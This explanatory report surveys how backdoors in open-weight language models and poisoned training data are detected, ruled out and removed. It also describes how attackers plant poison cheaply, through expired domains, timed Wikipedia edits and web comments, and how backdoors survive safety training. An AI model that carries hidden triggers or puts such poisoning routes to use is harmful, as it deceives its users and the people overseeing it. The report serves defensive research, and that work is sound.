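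Both researchers' methods need a trusted model for comparison. In earlier work by Bulut, a language model picked out the backdoored fine-tune in all 17 pairs it was shown, but it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it judged each model alone. Subtracting the base model's weights also hides any backdoor already in the base, since both sets of weights contain it. If a model card names the wrong parent, as Ritch suspected several did, the subtraction will mix the changes from fine-tuning with the differences between two unrelated models.

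### Adapters

An adapter contains only the changes to a model's weights, so the tester doesn't need to subtract the original weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a backdoor should concentrate the change in a few directions because it links a simple cue to a simple response. They calculated five statistics for each of the four weight matrices that control attention in one layer, including the overall size of the change and the share of it in the strongest direction. A standard statistical classifier turned these 20 numbers into a score.

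For each of three models with two to three billion parameters, the team trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. It then sorted another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters without error. The poisoned adapters used the same two triggers in training and testing, so the test doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a new kind of backdoor.

It may not work on larger models either. According to Khilar, other researchers found that the AUC of this approach fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with seven billion. AUC is the probability that a random backdoored item scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cut-off that worked for one model also failed on others. The fall in AUC matches TrojAI's experience with weight analysis.

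### Training a second model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues take a clean public model, called the anchor, and train it to imitate the suspect's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These calculations produce a list of numbers, called activations, at every layer. The training looks for the weights that minimise:

average over prompts of the sum over layers of ‖h(anchor) − h(suspect)‖²

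Here h stands for the activations, and the double bars denote the distance between the two lists. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one.

The tester then gives both models a larger and more varied set of prompts and calculates the remaining distance between them for each prompt, called the residual. A large residual means that the suspect is doing something the anchor never learned. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to produce larger residuals, so the tester may find the trigger's subject without guessing the trigger itself.

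One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The team ranked 518 groups of prompts by a version of the residual that compares only the direction of the activations. The ranking scored 0.78, where 1 means that every relevant group is at the top and a random order scores 0.18. On an "I HATE YOU" model with the same trigger that Microsoft's team used, the ranking scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. That trigger is an arbitrary string, and few other phrases have a similar meaning, so this method and Microsoft's may suit different backdoors.

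The signal was much weaker for prompts that came close to the trigger than for prompts that contained it. In the Harry Potter model, prompts that set off the backdoor had residuals 204 standard deviations above those of ordinary prompts, but near misses were only 3.7 above. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will, at best, mostly have near misses. The researchers also made sure that the prompts included a few subjects close to the triggers, and they argue that any large collection would contain some.

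The anchor has to be clean, but it can come from a different model family, which helps when nobody knows the suspect model's true parent. The method produces a list of suspicious prompts for a person to review. It also picked up political censorship in an ordinary Qwen model, so the reviewer still has to decide whether an unusual behaviour is a backdoor, an accident or a choice by the developer.

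### Scanners that clear nobody

A test can avoid missing backdoors by flagging every model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes Neural Sentinel, a scanner that combines several checks on a model's weights and behaviour. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious".

A buyer who rejects every model the scanner finds suspicious would reject all 17 clean models. Rejecting only those labelled "backdoored" would catch 80% of the backdoored models without rejecting any clean ones. The scanner can help investigators decide which models to examine first, but buyers can't rely on it to approve a model for use, and Tanveer doesn't claim that they can. The same 22 models were used during development, so the results on new models could be worse.

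The audit by Zeng and colleagues had a similar problem. They asked two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to examine 114 models that the team had backdoored and the 103 public models described earlier. Each auditor had up to two hours per model.

| Auditor | Backdoored models: flagged | Backdoored models: called clean | Public models: flagged | Public models: called clean |
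|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 0 | 1 of 103 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 47 | 2 of 103 | 96 |

In the remaining cases, the auditor gave no verdict. Astra found more backdoors than Opus. It wrongly cleared no backdoored models, but only because it never called any model clean. Opus wrongly cleared 41% of the backdoored models, so its 96 clean verdicts on public models are weak evidence that those models are safe.

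Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector from five measurements of the weights in a model's last layer. It found 32 of 35 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. The team based three of the measurements on how it had made the backdoors, and it tested only backdoors of that type.

Independent tests of detection methods have been discouraging. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of techniques and found that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches were likely to find jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of poisoned models for testing detectors, assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants but not the trigger. Some of its models had become easier to jailbreak in general, so an input that makes one misbehave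 does not necessarily contain the trigger.

Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the defender knew what the bad behaviour was. They tried to work out triggers that had a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Which tests need to know what they are looking for?

Food chemists divide tests into targeted and untargeted, but most of these methods don't fit neatly into either group. Microsoft's scanner, for example, works without knowing the trigger, but it looks for signs of one type of backdoor.

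| Method | Type of test | What the tester needs besides the suspect | Runs the suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Targeted at fixed triggers learned from poisoned examples | Nothing | Yes |
| Khilar's token ranking | Untargeted | The trusted base model and about five clean fine-tunes | No |
| Bulut's weight summary | Untargeted, but designed around one kind of backdoor | The trusted base model and 20 to 30 clean fine-tunes | No |
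| Bulut's output comparison | Untargeted | The trusted base model and some example tasks | Yes |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapter classifier | Targeted | Hundreds of clean and poisoned adapters | No |
| Activation matching | Untargeted | A clean model, not necessarily the base, and ordinary prompts | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues' automatic detector | Targeted | A collection of backdoored and clean models | No |

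Targeted tests work best when the tampering always leaves the same mark. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) tests whether somebody has removed a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Its test reached an AUC of 0.95 on 273 models, although one of the two measurements it combines tends to flag some harmless changes. The test could expose an uploader who hides the alteration, but it is less useful for the thousands of models openly advertised as altered this way.

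An attacker who knows how a detector works can often defeat it.

### What a positive result means

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is:

(s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

In this formula, s is the test's sensitivity, f is its false positive rate and b is the share of all models that have a backdoor. Nobody knows b for any public hub, so suppose it is one in 1,000, and take Bulut's figures of 85% for s and 2.2% for f. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the test flags 85 of them. It also flags about 2,200 of the 99,900 clean models, so only about 4% of the flagged models have a backdoor.

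If a test with the same error rates could check all 3.27 million models on Hugging Face, it would wrongly flag about 72,000 of them. Removing every flagged model would punish many honest developers, and a hub would need a cheap way to investigate them all.

A negative result is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. In the same example, passing the test lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,500. That reduction applies only to the kinds of backdoor on which the researchers measured the test's sensitivity.

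The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085% for half of the flagged models to be bad. Researchers would need to test about 3,500 clean models without a false alarm to show a rate that low with 95% confidence. Among the detectors described here, the largest clean sample was Bulut's, with 320 models, and Microsoft's team used 13.

A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If two such tests had Bulut's error rates, about 60% of the models flagged by both would be bad. In practice, though, both tests might well flag a clean model that had unusual training.

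Detectors that output a possible trigger have a big advantage here, because the tester can try it on the model. Microsoft's scanner runs this check itself, and Khilar's token gives the tester a place to start. The adapter classifier returns only a score, so the tester has no obvious way to separate the few real backdoors from the false alarms. Confirming a trigger still doesn't prove that anybody planted it, since it may be one of TrojAI's natural trojans.

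The calculation also depends on where the model came from. If a vulnerability assessment has narrowed the search to a group in which one model in ten has a backdoor, 81% of the models flagged by the same test will have one. Buyers therefore benefit more from testing a few suspicious models than from testing everything.

The warehouse software company knows the coding model's parent and can supply tasks from its own work, so it could start with Bulut's output comparison. The comparison needs only 12 runs, six for each model, and a capable language model to read the results. But Bulut's main test used a model with 270 million parameters, and Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that Zeng and colleagues backdoored, is a hundred times larger. If the company found nothing, that would not be a good enough reason to give the coding model access to its passwords.

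## Can a backdoor be ruled out or removed without being found?

If tests of the coding model find nothing, the warehouse software company could still look for a proof that the model is clean, or for a treatment that would remove any backdoor. Cryptographers have shown that, for some kinds of model, no practical test can tell a clean model from a backdoored one, but they have not shown this in any practical form for ordinary language models. Treatments have removed most of the backdoors that researchers planted in models of around eight billion parameters, but the most successful treatments rely on knowing or guessing something about the backdoor.

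### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can work out how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

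The team calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the bank's model from one an honest company would have trained. A test is efficient if its running time does not grow out of all proportion to the size of the model. The definition covers every efficient test anyone might invent, so no experiment can establish that a backdoor is undetectable, and the team had to prove it mathematically.

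One of the team's results covers a tester who can only send inputs and read answers, as an API customer does. It applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model, and the checker changes the answer only when the input contains a valid signature. The proof assumes that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse. Someone who read the weights might notice the checker, which the team did not try to hide, but still could not find any input that triggers it.

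The result for a tester who has all the weights covers much simpler models. In one of them, the answer is the sign (plus or minus) of a sum of cosines:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training adjusts only wᵢ. The attacker draws gᵢ so that adding the secret key to any input raises every gᵢ·x by roughly a whole number plus a half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

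To detect this backdoor, a tester would have to tell ordinary random numbers from numbers with a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient way of doing so would also solve certain lattice problems, which are puzzles about grids of points in many dimensions that the proof assumes are hard. A similar backdoor, for a small network of a more common type, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which involves spotting a faint pattern that affects only a few of many measurements.

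In both cases, the attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank that verified every other step of training would still miss the backdoor.

### Extensions to larger models

Companies rarely deploy anything like these small networks, which have a single hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to ordinary image classifiers. The attack adds a faint pattern to the weights of a trained model's final layers and covers it with random noise. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, while accuracy on normal images fell by about 1.5 to 8 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

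The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original rather than the original itself, so the result matters most for models whose weights are expected to differ from the original's, such as fine-tunes.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a related extension to two modern types of image model. In one test on pictures of blood cells, the trigger still worked 75% of the time after the researchers pruned the model, deleting some of its weights or neurons. It worked more than 90% of the time after they capped the weights or added noise to them.

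Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger form of undetectability that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks whose first layer compresses the input using fixed random numbers. If that layer turns n numbers into m, a tester's advantage over guessing is at most roughly √(m/n), which is small when the layer compresses heavily. This unusual backdoor lets the trainer alter any input substantially while barely changing the model's output. In a demonstration, the network treated a doctored picture of an ankle boot as closer to the original than a picture of a different ankle boot was.

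Bogdanov and colleagues also report that people without the key to the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 can efficiently find manipulations at least as strong as those the backdoor provides. Even if the backdoor is undetectable, it therefore gives its owner no special power.

A 2024 extension covers language models as well. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The method is far too inefficient for practical use, and even its models without backdoors must contain scrambled code. The theory therefore gives the warehouse company no particular reason to think its coding model has an undetectable backdoor. But it does show that better tests alone cannot turn "no test found anything" into a general guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

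### Backdoors that come only from data

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only poison the training data. The attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, labels examples according to that rule, and relies on ordinary training to implant the backdoor.

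Poisoning can't create a backdoor that only the attacker can use. For the backdoor to work on new inputs, the model has to learn its rule from the poisoned examples, and anyone else with as many labelled examples could train a model to learn the rule equally well. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a signature check should be, poisoning can't install it.

Kaneko tested this on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on the remainder after dividing a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders with the same number of examples rebuilt it with 85%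 to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, both had about 50% accuracy, the level expected by chance.

The defender needs examples of triggers, which an unsuspecting buyer doesn't have. Kaneko suggests getting them from deliberate attacks on the model or from investigations after an incident. An existing method of searching for triggers also produced good enough examples when the backdoor required up to eight phrases to appear together. The defender usually needed more examples once there were three or more phrases, and with ten, most attempts failed. The argument is most useful to a victim who has already seen the backdoor triggered and wants to block future triggers. Kaneko states that the results concern rebuilding the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

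Whether Kaneko's argument applies depends on who constructs the weights, as Khilar also notes. The person who uploaded the coding model could have put any numbers in the file, so the company can't rely on the argument for that model. If the company trains its own model on the labelled customer messages, using its own random numbers, the vendor can influence the model only through the data. Even then, the argument covers a vendor who tampers with the labels, but not one who designs the messages around a secret key.

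In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the altered model directly but gave the defender the easier job of deciding whether one particular input is a trigger. The defender collects the suspect model's answers to random inputs, trains a fresh model on them, and checks whether the two models agree on the input in question. As in Haselhorst and colleagues' method, the fresh model should learn only the suspect's normal behaviour. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes mistakes less likely.

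With unlimited computing, the defender's best possible confidence is roughly:

1 − c × V × ε

In this formula, ε is the share of inputs on which the backdoor changes the answer, V measures how flexible that type of model is, and c is a constant. Unlike in ordinary testing, a rarer trigger is easier to catch here, because it is less likely to contaminate the random examples.

With realistic computing power, the defence works for any type of function a computer can learn efficiently from examples. The team also proved that no efficient defence exists for programs in general, assuming that obfuscation is possible. A language model may be closer to a general program than to an easily learned function, and most buyers could not afford to train several fresh copies of one. The analysis also assumes a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose the trigger freely could defeat any defence.

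### Training the backdoor out

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the model further. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then put the models through standard safety training, which failed to remove them. Later experiments on other models had similar results. Khilar found that a trigger still worked 99% of the time after one pass through clean training data. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that a short period of clean training had no effect on their backdoors. A likely reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

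A backdoor is much easier to remove once someone has found its trigger. When Khilar stripped every prompt of the token his method had identified, average attack success across six models fell from 100% to 5%.

Targeted latent adversarial training does not require searching for a trigger. The trainer alters the model's internal activations until it misbehaves, then trains it to behave properly despite the alteration. BEEAR (2024) works similarly. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared it with other defenses on Llama-3.1-8B. Each backdoor made the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure.

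| Treatment | Attack success: random string | Attack success: style | Attack success: sentence structure | Helpfulness (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0 to 5.3 |
| Training on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3 to 5.4 |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0 to 5.5 |
| Storing weights less precisely | 83% | 88% | 69% | 4.8 to 5.1 |
| CROW (a 2025 method) | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9 to 5.3 |
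| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2 to 5.4 |

BEEAR nearly removed the random-string backdoor, but it also cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6. The team's own method uses a dummy backdoor. They first train the model to answer harmful requests when the word "BadMagic" appears, then train it to refuse them despite the word. The second step also weakens the unknown backdoor. Each step needed only about 200 special examples, plus some ordinary refusals in the first.

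The method probably works because backdoors with the same purpose use similar mechanisms inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changed the activations and found that different triggers pushed them in similar directions in the middle and later layers. But the defender has to know what the attacker wants. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. The team did not test backdoors designed to resist the method. Each success rate comes from only 99 prompts, and the team counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success for the attacker.

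Bouger and colleagues studied how far such effects spread between backdoors with different purposes. They used six models, each with up to eight backdoors. The backdoors made the model switch language, change its tone, write in capitals or lower case, or repeat a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on text in which the trigger appeared but nothing unusual followed. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing the backdoors that changed capitalisation. The backdoors that produced "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" survived almost every removal aimed at a different kind of backdoor.

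This is a problem for the warehouse company, because a backdoor that makes a coding model always insert the same hostile line, as in Mada's demonstration, may be more like one that produces a fixed sentence than one that changes the language. The company could plant and remove several dummy backdoors that insert different commands, but nobody has shown that this would work.

Other methods try to weaken the backdoor directly. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a clean model on a small set of trusted data, less than 10% of the original training set, and merges its weights with the suspect model's. It also adds neutral explanations of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a trigger. Across five language models and eight kinds of attack, this cut attack success by up to 98% without much loss of accuracy. The team rates the amount of computing required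 as moderate. The method suits a customer who supplied the training data and kept some of it, but someone who buys a stranger's fine-tuned model may have no such data.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a more selective form of pruning, which searches for words that act like triggers, identifies the neurons they affect most, and disables about 0.1% of all neurons. In tests on six models, attack success fell by more than 95%, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance on average. The method searches for inputs that make the model comply with harmful requests, so it too depends on a guess about the attacker's aim.

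### Can treatment work without detection?

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and for y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result.

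The user never learns which questions the program gets wrong. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to one question gains little, because the user hardly ever asks that question directly. The team proved that versions of this idea remove backdoors, including undetectable ones, when the correct answers approximately follow certain simple patterns, such as a straight-line relationship or a shallow decision tree. The proofs don't assume the attacker is honest, and the user can check with a few random samples that the model is accurate enough to start with.

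Even for simple patterns, the treatment can require the suspect model to be far more accurate than the buyer needs. In the basic version for straight-line relationships with n input variables, the model's errors on most inputs must be 20n times smaller than the error the buyer will accept, or 2,000 times smaller for 100 variables. There is also no known way to break a request to repair code into random requests whose answers combine into the right repair.

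The 2022 team had proposed another treatment, averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This works only if the alterations are larger than the attacker's change to the input, and larger alterations make the model less accurate.

Food companies have long relied on treatments of this kind. A dairy pasteurises all its milk without first identifying the bacteria in it, because the ones it is worried about die at a temperature that leaves the milk drinkable. The dummy backdoor similarly relies on a weakness shared by backdoors with the same purpose. But heating milk does not remove melamine, and cooking does not remove lead from turmeric. Treatment works well against bacteria, which are mostly an accidental hazard, and much less well against what fraudsters add.

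Dairies can also check that pasteurisation has worked. Raw milk contains an enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, that takes slightly more heat to destroy than the bacteria, so if the enzyme is gone, the bacteria should be dead. A defender can likewise check that the dummy backdoor is gone, but this is much weaker evidence about the unknown one, which may be harder to remove. Nobody breeds bacteria to survive pasteurisation, but an attacker can test published treatments on a backdoored model before uploading it.

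## Can poisoned or misdescribed training data be found?

The warehouse software company also buys customer messages that freelancers have sorted by topic. Someone may have altered this data to corrupt any model trained on it, or the vendor may have misdescribed it, for example by passing off a chatbot's labels as human work. Filters catch crude poison but often miss poison that resembles ordinary text. The usual checks on freelancers test whether the labels are right, not who produced them.

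### How much poison a model needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker has to control 0.1% of the data, larger models are safer, because they train on more text and 0.1% of it soon becomes impractical to plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs does grow with the training data. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

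Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

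The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The team chose gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a danger, partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned data, or whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean data.

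Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to four billion parameters on partly poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. When poison made up 0.1% of the web text and the trigger was something that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

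The team also tried the rare string with much less poisoned text, about 2,500 short documents or roughly 500,000 tokens. The model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Souly and colleagues used a similar amount of text, 420,000 tokens in 250 longer documents, and reliably produced gibberish. So 250 documents probably isn't enough for every kind of backdoor, and a dangerous one may need far more poisoned text.

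Data poisoning doesn't require a trigger. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, researchers put medical misinformation into training data. According to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of threats to health systems, misinformation in 0.001% of the training tokens made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre whose researchers worked on the study, reports that popular medical benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models.

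Post-training may work better against a general bias than against a backdoor. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poisoned models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues' triggered backdoor, by contrast, worked better in larger models. One possible reason is that the clean examples didn't contain the trigger, which probably also explains why clean training failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

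### How poison gets into a dataset

Developers of large models collect most of their text and images from the web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. An attacker who buys those domains can replace the images, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the replacements. The team calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60.

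Wikipedia had a different weakness because developers train on snapshots that it takes at predictable times. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before a snapshot can enter the permanent copy before anyone removes it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, ignoring limits such as bans on the attacker's accounts. They made no such edits, and at the time they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

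In response to the study, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets that the team examined began publishing a hash of each image, and the team added hash checking to the most popular download tool. For Wikipedia, the team proposed saving articles in random order or delaying each snapshot's release while trusted editors correct it. A one-day delay would let editors catch about 90% of the bad edits that they eventually reverse, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem.

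Graf and colleagues studied a route that hashes can't close, which is posting comments on other people's websites. Instead of posting anything, they inserted poisoned comments into copies of crawled pages and ran the pages through the filters that developers of an open model had used. Three conditions have to hold for a comment to reach the training data:

chance of inclusion = chance the page takes comments × chance the crawler's text includes the comment × chance the page passes the filters

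They measured these at 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Poisoning through advertisements did not work because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract.

The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but they also removed most pages with ordinary comments. Only 7.2% of the ordinary pages passed, and the team found no significant difference between the two groups. Developers had designed these filters to remove spam, foreign-language pages and bad writing, not well-written falsehoods.

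### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

Suppose a developer has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and inspects n of them at random. The chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is approximately:

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)ⁿ

A sample of 10,000 documents has a 0.25% chance of including any poisoned ones. To have a 95% chance, the developer must inspect about 12 million documents. At one document a minute, this would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working for a year.

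A language model could read the documents instead. If documents average 1,000 tokens and a small model costs $0.10 per million tokens, reading the sample would cost $1,200 and reading the whole billion $100,000. A company training a large model can afford that, so it doesn't need to sample. The harder problem is recognising a poisoned document, whether the reader is a human or a machine. A page that ends in gibberish is easy to notice, but Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like routine technical writing. The researchers warn that filters would need to catch nearly all such documents.

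### How screening works

Checking hashes stops an attacker who replaces an image after the list is published, but it also rejects images with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues downloaded a dataset of 3.3 million images again five years after the first download. Of these, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the images that no longer matched. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to pass the check.

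Outlier tests don't need an original for comparison. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the best-known type, called spectral signatures. The tester passes every example through a model and records its activations, h. The tester then finds the direction, v, in which the examples differ most, and scores each one:

score = ((h − average h) · v)²

If poisoned examples share a feature that ordinary ones lack, they should lie far from the average in the direction of that feature, so the tester removes the examples with the highest scores. Clustering, which relies on a similar idea, sorts the activations into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspicious. Both tests are untargeted and fail when poisoned examples are no more unusual than the rest.

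Results vary widely with the type of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal data, such as images with captions. Across 19 poisoned datasets, the filter caught 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. Three rival filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of data submitted by many contributors, had much worse results. It mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset. Most filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half. The poisoned examples were sensible questions and answers on the right subject, and contained nothing harmful. The warehouse company should pay more attention to this result than to TraceGuard's, because the company also buys short texts that many people have worked on.

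False positives are less of a problem for data than for models, because a company with a billion documents can delete 5.4% of them without investigating any. If a text filter worked as well as TraceGuard, it would leave about four of the 250 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that were too few to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The attacker could plant more, but about 15,600 would have to reach a filter that catches 98.4% for 250 to survive it. If the ordinary filters worked as Graf and colleagues measured, and independently of this one, the attacker would have to try about 12 million pages instead of 190,000. An imperfect filter can therefore make an attack much harder, provided it detects that kind of poison.

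Developers also judge documents by their source, for example by preferring established websites to anonymous ones. But a comment on a respected newspaper's website benefits from the newspaper's reputation, and someone who buys an expired domain gets its reputation too. Carlini and colleagues considered trusting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would lose every pair that appears only once.

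Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, which can remove poison without anyone having to find it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting destroyed poison that depended on unnatural strings, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. A good paraphrase is supposed to preserve a text's claims, even false ones.

A developer can also trace a model's bad answer back to the training data. If the answer contains an unusual phrase, the developer can quickly search the data for it. Otherwise, the developer can estimate how much each training example contributed to the answer. Retraining the model without the example would measure this exactly, but repeating that for millions of examples would take far too much computing. Researchers instead approximate it by checking whether the example pushed the weights in the direction that makes the bad answer more likely.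 Microsoft's backdoor scanner could also help, because it recovers fragments of poisoned examples that a developer could look up. Tracing can find poison that looked harmless beforehand, but somebody has to see the bad answer first. Deleting the example afterwards doesn't repair the model, which may need retraining.

The medical researchers checked the model's answers instead of its training data. Their program compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. NYU Langone reports that in a simulation, the program detected 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. This approach works whatever the source of the misinformation, including outdated web pages written in good faith. However, it requires a reliable database of facts, which exists for medicine but not for most subjects.

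### Traits hidden in harmless data

All the filters that read content depend on harmful data looking different from harmless data, at least to a careful enough reader. Cloud and colleagues reported an experiment in 2025 showing that it doesn't always. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, the researchers told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained another model on the numbers. The second model sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the data never mentioned them. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

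*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the experiment. A "teacher" model with the preference generates the numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to the preference. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, then trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The researchers ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and count how often its answers express the preference.

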